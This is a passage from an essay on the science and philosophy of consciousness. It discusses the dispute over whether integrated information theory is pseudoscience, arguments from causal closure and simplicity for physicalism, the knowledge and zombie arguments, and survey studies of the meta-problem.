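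Surgeons can't do this, but INTREPID's question about silent neurons raises the same problem, because IIT predicts a change in experience that the person's report wouldn't reveal. The substitution argument therefore does little to weaken a claim that some brain activity goes with experience in people, but it does more to weaken a claim that experience would change in a way that nothing the person says or does could reveal.

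### The dispute over whether IIT is science

In June 2023 the Cogitate researchers presented their first results in New York, and some news reports described IIT as a leading or dominant theory. According to the magazine Forskning & Framsteg, the coverage angered the neuroscientist Megan Peters, who objected that most reports mentioned only two of the dozens of theories. Her former mentor, Hakwan Lau, began drafting a protest. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that 124 scientists and philosophers signed the resulting open letter, published on 16 September, which called IIT pseudoscience.

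According to The Conversation, the letter makes three main claims. The first is that IIT isn't a leading theory and that the experiment didn't test its central ideas. The second is that public acceptance of IIT could affect the treatment of coma patients and debates about abortion, animal testing and AI. The third is that IIT is pseudoscience. In the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, the letter supports this charge by saying IIT implies that an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious, possibly more so than a human, and that clumps of human cells grown in a dish and very early fetuses could be conscious too. The letter says that many people regard such claims as untestable.

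Some critics of IIT disagreed with the letter. Hoel, who did his doctorate with Tononi and has since written about the theory's failures, defended IIT in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*. He objected to a panel of experts declaring ideas misinformation. Another critic, writing in The Conversation, pointed to a survey from 2018 and 2019 in which almost half of consciousness researchers had called IIT probably or definitely promising.

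The two sides continued the argument in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, where the critics set out the objections in their letter at greater length. Tononi and his colleagues answered that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact", as The New York Times reported. *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, by Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, says that IIT starts from experience itself and accounts for it in objective, testable terms. They regard the accusation as a sign of crisis among researchers who assume that consciousness is a kind of computation. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge critically and hoped that the field could learn from the dispute.

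A strange implication is not by itself a good reason to call a theory pseudoscience. As Kleiner and Hoel point out, a prediction about a grid of logic gates can't show IIT is wrong without independent evidence about what the grid experiences. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, also think critics have exaggerated this implication. An inactive grid could have an enormous phi, but according to IIT its experience would be like an empty space in which nothing ever happened. They admit this is still counterintuitive.

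The letter's claim that nobody has tested IIT's central idea is better supported. Barrett and colleagues say phi isn't even well defined for a real brain. Calculating it requires the probability of each possible next state given only the present state, but a brain's next state, as researchers normally model it, usually depends on its earlier states too. Researchers have therefore measured proxies such as the PCI. Nobody can say how far a proxy might be from the true value, so it is not an approximation. Gross domestic product, for instance, is a proxy for a country's standard of living, while Newton's theory approximates a rocket's path with an error that physicists can calculate.

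He and colleagues found further difficulties in networks small enough for phi to be well defined. In one network of four units, leaving one unit unrecorded meant that phi could be anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits, when the maximum for any four-unit network is 1.21. In another case, an arbitrarily small change in how reliable one unit was made phi drop from 1.13 to 0.33. Researchers can still establish that phi is above some value if they can record and control every unit, but they have nothing like that access to a brain.

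Barrett and colleagues distinguish a strong version of IIT from a weak one. The strong version identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities wherever they occur. The weak version claims only that measures of integration and differentiation help explain differences in consciousness in particular situations, such as sleep and anaesthesia. The PCI results support the weak version, but they are equally compatible with the strong one and arguably with GNWT. The weak version is ordinary science, since a few results on sleeping or anaesthetised people could count against it. To test the strong version, its supporters would first have to define phi for brains. They would then need a way to check what the theory implies about logic gates and unfolded networks, and neither side has much reason to trust any reports these systems make.

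## What experiment leaves undecided about the nature of consciousness

Physicalists and dualists can agree about which brain activity goes with each experience, but many physicalists think the experimental evidence already favours their view. Their two best arguments for this start from how closely the mind depends on the brain and from what makes our bodies move.

### The dependence of the mind on the brain

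In the article on the Internet Infidels website, Melnyk adds an argument from neuroscience to the induction from past successes. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Whenever a person is in a mental state, some distinctive kind of activity has to be going on in the brain at the same time.
2. Physicalism explains this better than dualism does.
3. So it is evidence for physicalism.

The evidence that mental states depend on brain activity comes largely from brain scans. Particular regions become more active when people listen to words, read silently or clench a fist. The same happens when they do mental arithmetic, picture a scene or attend to a part of the body that nothing is touching. If people had souls that could think without a brain, one might expect the soul to do tasks like these by itself.

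A scan can show that brain activity accompanies a task, but not that the task requires it. Anaesthetics and injuries like GY's provide some evidence of what is required, because they disrupt the brain and people then stop reporting certain experiences. Researchers could still miss an experience that involved no brain activity and that nobody could report, but that possibility is no reason to believe such experiences exist.

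Physicalism easily explains why the mind depends on the brain. If pain is a brain process, or is realised by one, it can't occur without the brain. Dualists have to add laws of nature that tie each mental state to some brain activity. Melnyk objects that this leaves them with an extra kind of thing and a huge number of extra laws. Dualists also have trouble explaining why a non-physical mind should need a brain at all, since it might have done its thinking alone and used the brain only to receive signals from the senses and send signals to the muscles.

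That is a good objection to belief in a soul that can think without a brain. It is weaker against property dualism, the view that experience is a non-physical property arising from brain activity. Property dualists expect the same dependence that Melnyk does, and they may not need a huge number of laws, since Chalmers hopes to find a few basic ones from which the rest would follow. Gertler, in *Dualism*, compares experience to a ghost that appears whenever someone lights candles and recites certain words. Even if this worked every time, as a matter of natural law, the ghost would not be physical.

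### Causal closure

The other argument starts from the effects of experience. If you burn your finger, it hurts, and you put it under cold water. The philosopher David Papineau argues roughly as follows:

1. Conscious experiences have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a complete physical cause.
3. The physical effects of experiences don't always have two separate causes, each sufficient on its own.
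4. So these experiences are part of the physical causes.

When you feel pain and pull your arm away, the movement has a complete physical cause in your nerves and brain. If the pain also caused the movement, and the movement didn't have two separate causes, then the pain must be part of what happened in your nerves and brain.

The claim that every physical effect has a complete physical cause is known as causal closure. Papineau traced its history in a 2001 article, *The Rise of Physicalism*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) gives a short version:

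- Early in the seventeenth century, many natural philosophers thought that matter moves only when other matter bumps into it. Leibniz saw that this left no way for Descartes's immaterial mind to move a body.
- Newton's physics allowed forces as well as collisions, and did not limit what kinds of force there could be. Early Newtonians accepted mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism.
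- In the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists accepted that energy is conserved. Mental forces could still exist, but they had to obey strict laws, because a force that arose spontaneously might create energy.
- In the twentieth century, physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found no effects that required forces unknown outside living bodies. By mid-century, few scientists still believed in special mental forces.

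Philosophers began publishing arguments of this kind for physicalism in the 1950s. Papineau takes the timing as a sign that they were responding to evidence and not just following a fashion. The blog post *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* praises his article but calls its historical account quick and in places openly speculative.

### Whether the evidence supports closure

Some scientists and philosophers have thought the conservation of energy establishes causal closure by itself. According to *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, one of them was Hermann von Helmholtz, who did much to establish the conservation principle in 1847. He thought a special life force would violate that principle by making perpetual motion possible. According to legend, he signed an oath in blood as a student that only ordinary physical and chemical forces act in living things.

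Papineau accepts that conservation of energy is not enough to establish closure, because it doesn't specify which kinds of energy exist. He therefore adds evidence from physiology, and points out that seemingly special forces have repeatedly turned out to come from a few basic ones. He considers closure "fully established by over a century of empirical research" (quoted in Gibb, *Physical Determinability*).

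Gibb replies that Papineau's argument needs two more assumptions. The first is that nothing can redistribute energy without supplying some. C. D. Broad denied this in 1925, when he suggested that mental events prompt transfers of energy between physical events without adding any. The second is that something non-physical could help determine a physical effect only by changing the amount or distribution of energy. Gibb denies this and proposes that mental events work by double prevention, in which one event prevents another that would have prevented the effect.

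Double prevention means preventing something that would have prevented an effect. Suppose an escort shoots down an enemy fighter that was about to shoot down a bomber, and the bomber then destroys its target. The escort made a difference to the target without transferring any energy to it. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* describes a world with two non-physical substances, one of which is always about to stop a billiard ball while the other always prevents it. The balls would move exactly as they do in our world, and nothing would break the laws of physics. The example shows that those laws don't logically imply closure, but it gives us little reason to doubt closure, because we have no evidence of any non-physical substance that would interfere if it weren't prevented.

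The physiological evidence matters more. Melnyk, in *From Materialism to Physicalism*, notes that neurophysiology textbooks mention no brain event that researchers needed an immaterial cause to explain. This is strong evidence against a mental force large enough to show up in single neurons, which researchers have studied closely. It is weaker evidence against a tiny influence spread over many neurons, because nobody has traced all the physical causes of even one decision.

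Some people look to quantum mechanics for a way the mind could affect physical events, because on some interpretations the physical past fixes only the chances of what happens next. But the mind would then have to change those chances, which would violate closure if closure is taken to mean that physical causes fix them completely. Suppose physics gives a neuron a 50 per cent chance of firing in a certain situation, and a decision raises the chance to 52 per cent. In 10,000 trials, the neuron should fire about 5,200 times instead of 5,000. That difference is four standard deviations, so researchers could easily detect the effect if they could repeat the situation exactly and calculate the 50 per cent chance, but at present they can do neither.

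*Causal closure principles and emergentism* points out that defenders of closure don't all mean the same thing by it. The word "cause" also raises a difficulty. Many philosophers think that fundamental physics contains no causes, because its laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time. If so, the successes of physics aren't examples of one physical event causing another, and closure can't be supported by collecting such examples. In response to a different worry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests restating the argument to say that earlier physical states, together with the laws, determine later ones or their chances. This seems to avoid most of the difficulty.

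### Pain without effects, and effects with two causes

An epiphenomenalist can accept closure and deny that pain has physical effects. This view conflicts with what nearly everyone believes about why people act. *In Defence of Interactionism* adds that, if epiphenomenalism is true, the justification of your beliefs about your experiences doesn't depend on the experiences themselves. Gertler thinks epiphenomenalism conflicts less with common sense than it first appears to.

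A dualist could also say that the pain and the brain activity are each enough on their own to move your arm, like two alarm clocks that go off together and would each have woken you. Two sufficient causes can coincide occasionally, but it would be strange if they did every time an experience affected what someone did.

Many physicalists seem to have the same problem. They think creatures with very different brains could feel pain, so pain can't be identical to one kind of neural activity. Both the pain and the neural activity then seem to cause the arm's movement. These physicalists reply that the two causes are not independent, because once the neural activity exists, nothing more is needed for the pain to exist. Dualists can't give this reply, because they think something more is needed.

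### What each view predicts

Causal closure, the principle that physical effects have sufficient physical causes, counts heavily against interactionist dualism, the view that a non-physical mind changes what happens in the brain. It counts much less against views that accept closure but hold that experience is more than physics describes. The table compares five views, including Goff's panpsychism, a form of Russellian monism on which matter is in itself made up of consciousness.

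| View | Gap in physical causation | Perfect correlation between brain activity and experience | Full physical explanation of why people say they are conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | No | Yes, though different brain activity might realise the same experience | Yes |
| Interactionist dualism | Usually yes | Possible but not required | Usually no |
| Epiphenomenalism | No | Yes, because of laws of nature | Yes |
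| Panpsychism (Russellian monism) | No | Yes | Yes, though it leaves out what the physical causes are in themselves |
| Illusionism | No | Yes, if "experience" means what people ordinarily report | Yes, and there is no further hard problem |

Interactionism is the easiest of these views to test, though versions like Gibb's don't predict a gap in the physical causes of brain activity. The other four agree on nearly everything an experimenter could observe. Looking for brain activity with no complete physical cause would test all four, but it couldn't distinguish between them, because they all predict that researchers will find none.

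Physicalism could have failed a simple test. Melnyk imagines early physiologists who trace the nerves that control movement up to the skull, then open it and find it empty. They would have had excellent reason to believe in a non-physical mind. Finding a brain was therefore evidence for physicalism, though an epiphenomenalist would also expect to find one.

An imperfect correlation between brain activity and experience would also be hard to detect. Suppose two people had exactly the same brain activity, but one experienced red and the other green. If physical causes determine what people say, both would give the same report, and researchers would record the correlation as intact.

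Gertler concludes that dualists can be just as hopeful about empirical science as physicalists. They can welcome every discovery in neuroscience and accept that consciousness evolved, that it follows natural laws, and that people should study it by collecting and organising evidence. They deny only that the finished theory will be purely physical, by which Gertler means that it will explain everything in terms of structure and dynamics (how things are arranged and how they change).

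### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Probability theory makes it clear why more data of the same kind can't decide between two views that predict the same thing. If E is the evidence, then:

P(physicalism | E) / P(dualism | E) = [P(physicalism) / P(dualism)] × [P(E | physicalism) / P(E | dualism)]

If both views make E equally likely, the last ratio is 1. Someone who started out thinking physicalism three times as likely as epiphenomenalism should still think so after seeing a thousand scans that both views predicted equally well. Any preference between them has to rest on something other than the scans, and physicalists usually appeal to simplicity.

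Melnyk argues that scientists routinely choose between hypotheses that fit the same evidence. For example, the hypothesis that a creator made the world look as though species had evolved fits all the evidence for evolution. Biologists can reject it without an experiment because evolution explains the evidence with fewer assumptions. Melnyk adds that evidence can support a hypothesis without ruling out every rival. A defendant's fingerprints on the murder weapon are evidence of guilt, even though someone might have framed the defendant.

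Melnyk therefore regards physicalism as a scientific hypothesis, though an unusually broad one. It resembles the claim that having an infectious disease is just being infected by a certain kind of microbe. Melnyk thinks we can accept such a hypothesis if we find it more probable than its rivals, even if its probability is below one half.

Gertler gives two reasons to doubt the argument from simplicity for physicalism. First, we can use simplicity to choose between theories only when they fit the data equally well, and dualists think physicalism leaves out what we learn from our own experience. Second, it is hard to show that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Michael Huemer objected that appealing to the success of science, where researchers prefer simple theories, takes the value of simplicity for granted, because we infer that successful theories are true on the grounds that their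 truth is the simplest explanation of their success. Elliott Sober argued that a preference for simplicity may be justified as a way of making better predictions, but perhaps not as a guide to truth.

Curve fitting is a case in which simplicity improves predictions. If ten noisy measurements lie roughly along a straight line, a complicated curve can pass through all ten, but it will usually predict the eleventh worse than the line does because it has fitted the noise. Physicalism's simplicity can't give it this advantage over epiphenomenalism, since the two make the same predictions about the next brain scan.

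Scientists do use simplicity to choose between theories, but using it to favour physicalism over dualism needs a philosophical defence. The creationist story is a poor comparison in one respect, because its only purpose is to fit the evidence for a rival theory, while dualists claim to have independent evidence. If they are right, physicalism is simpler only because it leaves something out. Otherwise, their extra laws explain nothing, and it seems reasonable to do without them.

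Both physicalist arguments depend on simplicity. Melnyk uses it to choose between two explanations of why the mind depends on the brain. Papineau's argument relies on it to dismiss the idea that every action has two separate causes, and physicalists also need it to answer epiphenomenalists.

### The explanatory gap and the case for dualism

Dualists begin from Levine's explanatory gap. Someone who knows how water molecules attract one another, and how temperature affects this, can see why ice keeps its shape and liquid water doesn't. But someone who knew everything about how neurons fire could still ask why the firing hurts. Dualists use two thought experiments to argue from this gap against physicalism.

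Frank Jackson's knowledge argument, from 1982, concerns a brilliant scientist named Mary:

1. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. So there is a fact about experience that she couldn't work out from the physical facts.
4. If the physical facts guaranteed all the others, she could have worked it out.
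5. So physicalism is false.

The zombie argument, which Chalmers developed in 1996, reaches the same conclusion from a creature that is physically exactly like you but has no experience:

1. We can conceive of such a creature without contradiction.
2. If we can conceive of it in this way, it could have existed.
3. If it could have existed, the physical facts don't guarantee experience.
4. So physicalism is false.

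Nobody in this debate needs to believe that zombies exist. Most dualists think the laws of nature ensure that anything physically identical to you is conscious, but that those laws could have been different.

One reply to both arguments is that nobody can imagine knowing every physical fact, so we can't be sure what Mary could work out or whether the idea of a zombie makes sense. Gertler answers that the details of the physical facts don't matter if all of them are about structure and dynamics. She adds that our ignorance of future physics should make physicalists less confident too.

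### Physicalist replies

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that identities don't need explaining. Suppose a historian asks why Samuel Clemens was always in the same town as Mark Twain. After learning that they were the same man, the historian has no coincidence left to explain. If pain is a certain brain process, asking why the two always occur together is equally misguided.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the gap refutes physicalism, but it doesn't give physicalists a reason to believe the identity. For that they have to rely on the correlation and on simplicity. Dualists will also say that the two cases differ, because anyone who knows enough about Twain's life can work out that he was Clemens, while no amount of information about neurons seems to reveal that their firing is pain.

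Other physicalists explain this difference by the way people think about experience. On their view, Mary gains a new concept when she sees red, called a phenomenal concept, which she can use only because she has had the experience. But the concept applies to a brain process she already knew about. Similarly, someone who has studied a map might know exactly where the station is, then arrive and think "it's here", which is a new thought about a location they already knew. Because phenomenal concepts are so different from the concepts of physics, we can imagine either applying without the other, which would explain why zombies seem possible.

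Gertler's main objection to this approach is that it requires what philosophers call brute necessities. The physical facts would have to guarantee the facts about experience, although nobody could ever understand why. We can understand why in the case of ice and water, and dualists think the same is true of everything else that physics explains. A physicalist can accept that consciousness is unusual in this respect but attribute the difference to how we think about consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers probably think that physicalism survives these arguments, though a significant minority disagree.

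Illusionists avoid the brute necessity by denying that experience has any special quality for the physical facts to guarantee. Keith Frankish, who named the view in 2016, thinks introspection misleads people about what their experience is like. On this view, when Mary sees red, she gains new abilities and her brain starts representing its own states in a new way, so it seems to her that she has discovered a non-physical quality. Many people find this incredible, because an experience that seems painful presumably is painful, whatever its cause. Illusionists accept that it hurts, but they still have to explain why it seems to involve more than a brain process can provide.

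### Carroll's zombies and Goff's answer

Carroll uses zombies to argue in favour of physicalism. In *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, Carroll begins from the laws of physics that govern everyday life, including everything that happens in our bodies, and says physicists already know them completely. Anyone who rejects physicalism must either say how consciousness changes what those laws predict or accept that it doesn't. The argument is aimed at people who choose the second option, and it compares two worlds in which matter behaves identically. One is purely physical, and in the other consciousness underlies everything. It runs roughly as follows:

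1. People in both worlds say that they have conscious experiences, and their words have the same physical explanation in both.
2. In the physical world, non-physical consciousness plays no part in that explanation.
3. So it plays no part in the other world either.
4. So what people say about their experience is no evidence that they live in the second world.

A zombie would fall in love, laugh at puppies and write books arguing that consciousness can't be physical. Anyone who believes zombies are conceivable would say the zombie is wrong. Carroll concludes that such a person can't use introspection as evidence that consciousness is non-physical, since a zombie would claim to have the same evidence.

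Goff answers that consciousness can still have effects in the world where it exists, even if unconscious stuff could produce the same behaviour somewhere else. He compares this to software that can run on different kinds of hardware. Carroll replies that an iron table and a wooden one will both keep a coffee cup from falling, so the iron doesn't help to explain why the cup stays up.

Goff and Carroll each seem to be right about a different point. If the table is iron, the iron is holding up the cup, and the possibility of a wooden table doesn't change that. Goff can therefore avoid epiphenomenalism. But someone who knows only what people say can't tell whether consciousness underlies matter, just as someone who knows only that the cup hasn't fallen can't tell what the table is made of. Goff needs other evidence, and the obvious candidate is experience itself, which each of us has whether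 or not we describe it. Carroll would ask how we could judge that this evidence favours panpsychism, since forming a judgement involves the brain, and a zombie's brain would do the same.

### The meta-problem

Researchers can explain people's claims about consciousness. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) uses the term "meta-problem" for the task of explaining why people think consciousness poses a hard problem. Strictly speaking, it is one of the easy problems, because saying "I can't see how this could be physical" is behaviour, and some mechanism in the brain presumably produces it. Psychologists can study who says such things and when, neuroscientists can look for the mechanism, and programmers can build systems that make similar claims.

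Chalmers uses the term "problem intuitions" for people's tendencies to judge that consciousness is especially puzzling. They include the thoughts that brain processes don't explain experience, that experience isn't physical, that Mary learns something, and that zombies are possible. Illusionists hope to explain all of these without mentioning any special property of experience, and then use the explanation in a debunking argument:

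1. We can fully explain why people believe that consciousness is non-physical without supposing that it is.
2. If so, people would have the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that they have it is little reason to think it true.

This argument is stronger against belief in a non-physical consciousness than against belief in consciousness itself. We could in principle explain why people believe in tables using only particles, light and brains, but tables would still be real, because some of those particles make them up. Likewise, a physicalist who isn't an illusionist can say that a full explanation of our beliefs about consciousness will include experience, described as a brain process. Chalmers takes illusionism seriously and has said that a materialist should be an illusionist, but he thinks consciousness is real and that explaining our judgements about it won't remove the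 hard problem.

In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, Papineau agrees that dualist intuitions matter and calls explaining them the key to a satisfactory account of consciousness. But he finds it very implausible that they come simply from the difference between physical and phenomenal concepts. If he is right, physicalists can use that difference to answer the knowledge argument but need something else to explain why people find dualism attractive.

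### How many people find consciousness puzzling

Chalmers expected problem intuitions to be common well beyond philosophy but called this an empirical question. In a 2018 study, Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo asked people whether science would someday fully explain various phenomena. The more a phenomenon seemed to involve subjective experience, the less likely people were to think science could explain it. But Justin Sytsma and Eyuphan Ozdemir pointed out that most people still thought science would succeed in the great majority of cases.

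In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz tested the intuitions more directly. Fifty-eight people in one study read that every pain involves activity in a certain part of the brain, and that the location of the activity determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read a similar story about water and H2O. They then rated, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain and that the feeling of pain is just that activity.

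Eighty-one per cent agreed that the activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79 per cent agreed that pain just is the activity. The average rating for the first claim was 4.38 for both pain and water. For the second it was 4.33 for pain and 4.59 for water, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The story might have encouraged people to agree. In a second study, with 64 people, Díaz gave some only part of the story and others no story at all. This made no detectable difference to their answers, and 81 and 77 per cent of the whole group agreed with the two claims about pain. This time, agreement was significantly higher for water than for pain. Díaz concluded from four studies that problem intuitions are not widespread, and that when people do have them, the causes have nothing to do with the nature of consciousness. In *No Problem* (2019), Sytsma and Ozdemir also reported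 a cross-cultural study as evidence that the intuitions are not widespread.

These results are a good reason not to assume that everyone finds consciousness mysterious, but they are less informative about whether it is mysterious. The samples were small, so the true figure in Díaz's first study could plausibly be 10 percentage points higher or lower than 81%. Someone can also agree that pain is just brain activity without having thought about Mary or zombies. Philosophers may be puzzled because they have noticed something others miss, or because they were trained to think in a way that creates the puzzle. To find out when the intuition appears, researchers could question the same people before and after they learn about the arguments.

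In *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, White doubts that work on the meta-problem, which is to explain why people say consciousness is puzzling, will make the hard problem easier. Each of the main positions can offer its own explanation, and White argues that we can't tell which is correct without first assuming one of the positions. That seems right for views that accept the same physical explanation. A physicalist and a panpsychist could agree about every neuron involved in saying "this can't be physical" but disagree about whether those neurons have a conscious inner nature.

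White's conclusion is less convincing if experiments reveal something unexpected about how the intuitions arise. If part of the process had no physical cause, interactionism would become much more plausible. If the intuitions depended mainly on something irrelevant, such as a question's wording, dualists would have to stop relying on them. Many results would be harder to interpret. For example, if people lost the intuitions after a neuroscience course, a physicalist could say they had corrected a mistake, while a dualist could say they had learned to overlook what they knew from their own experience.
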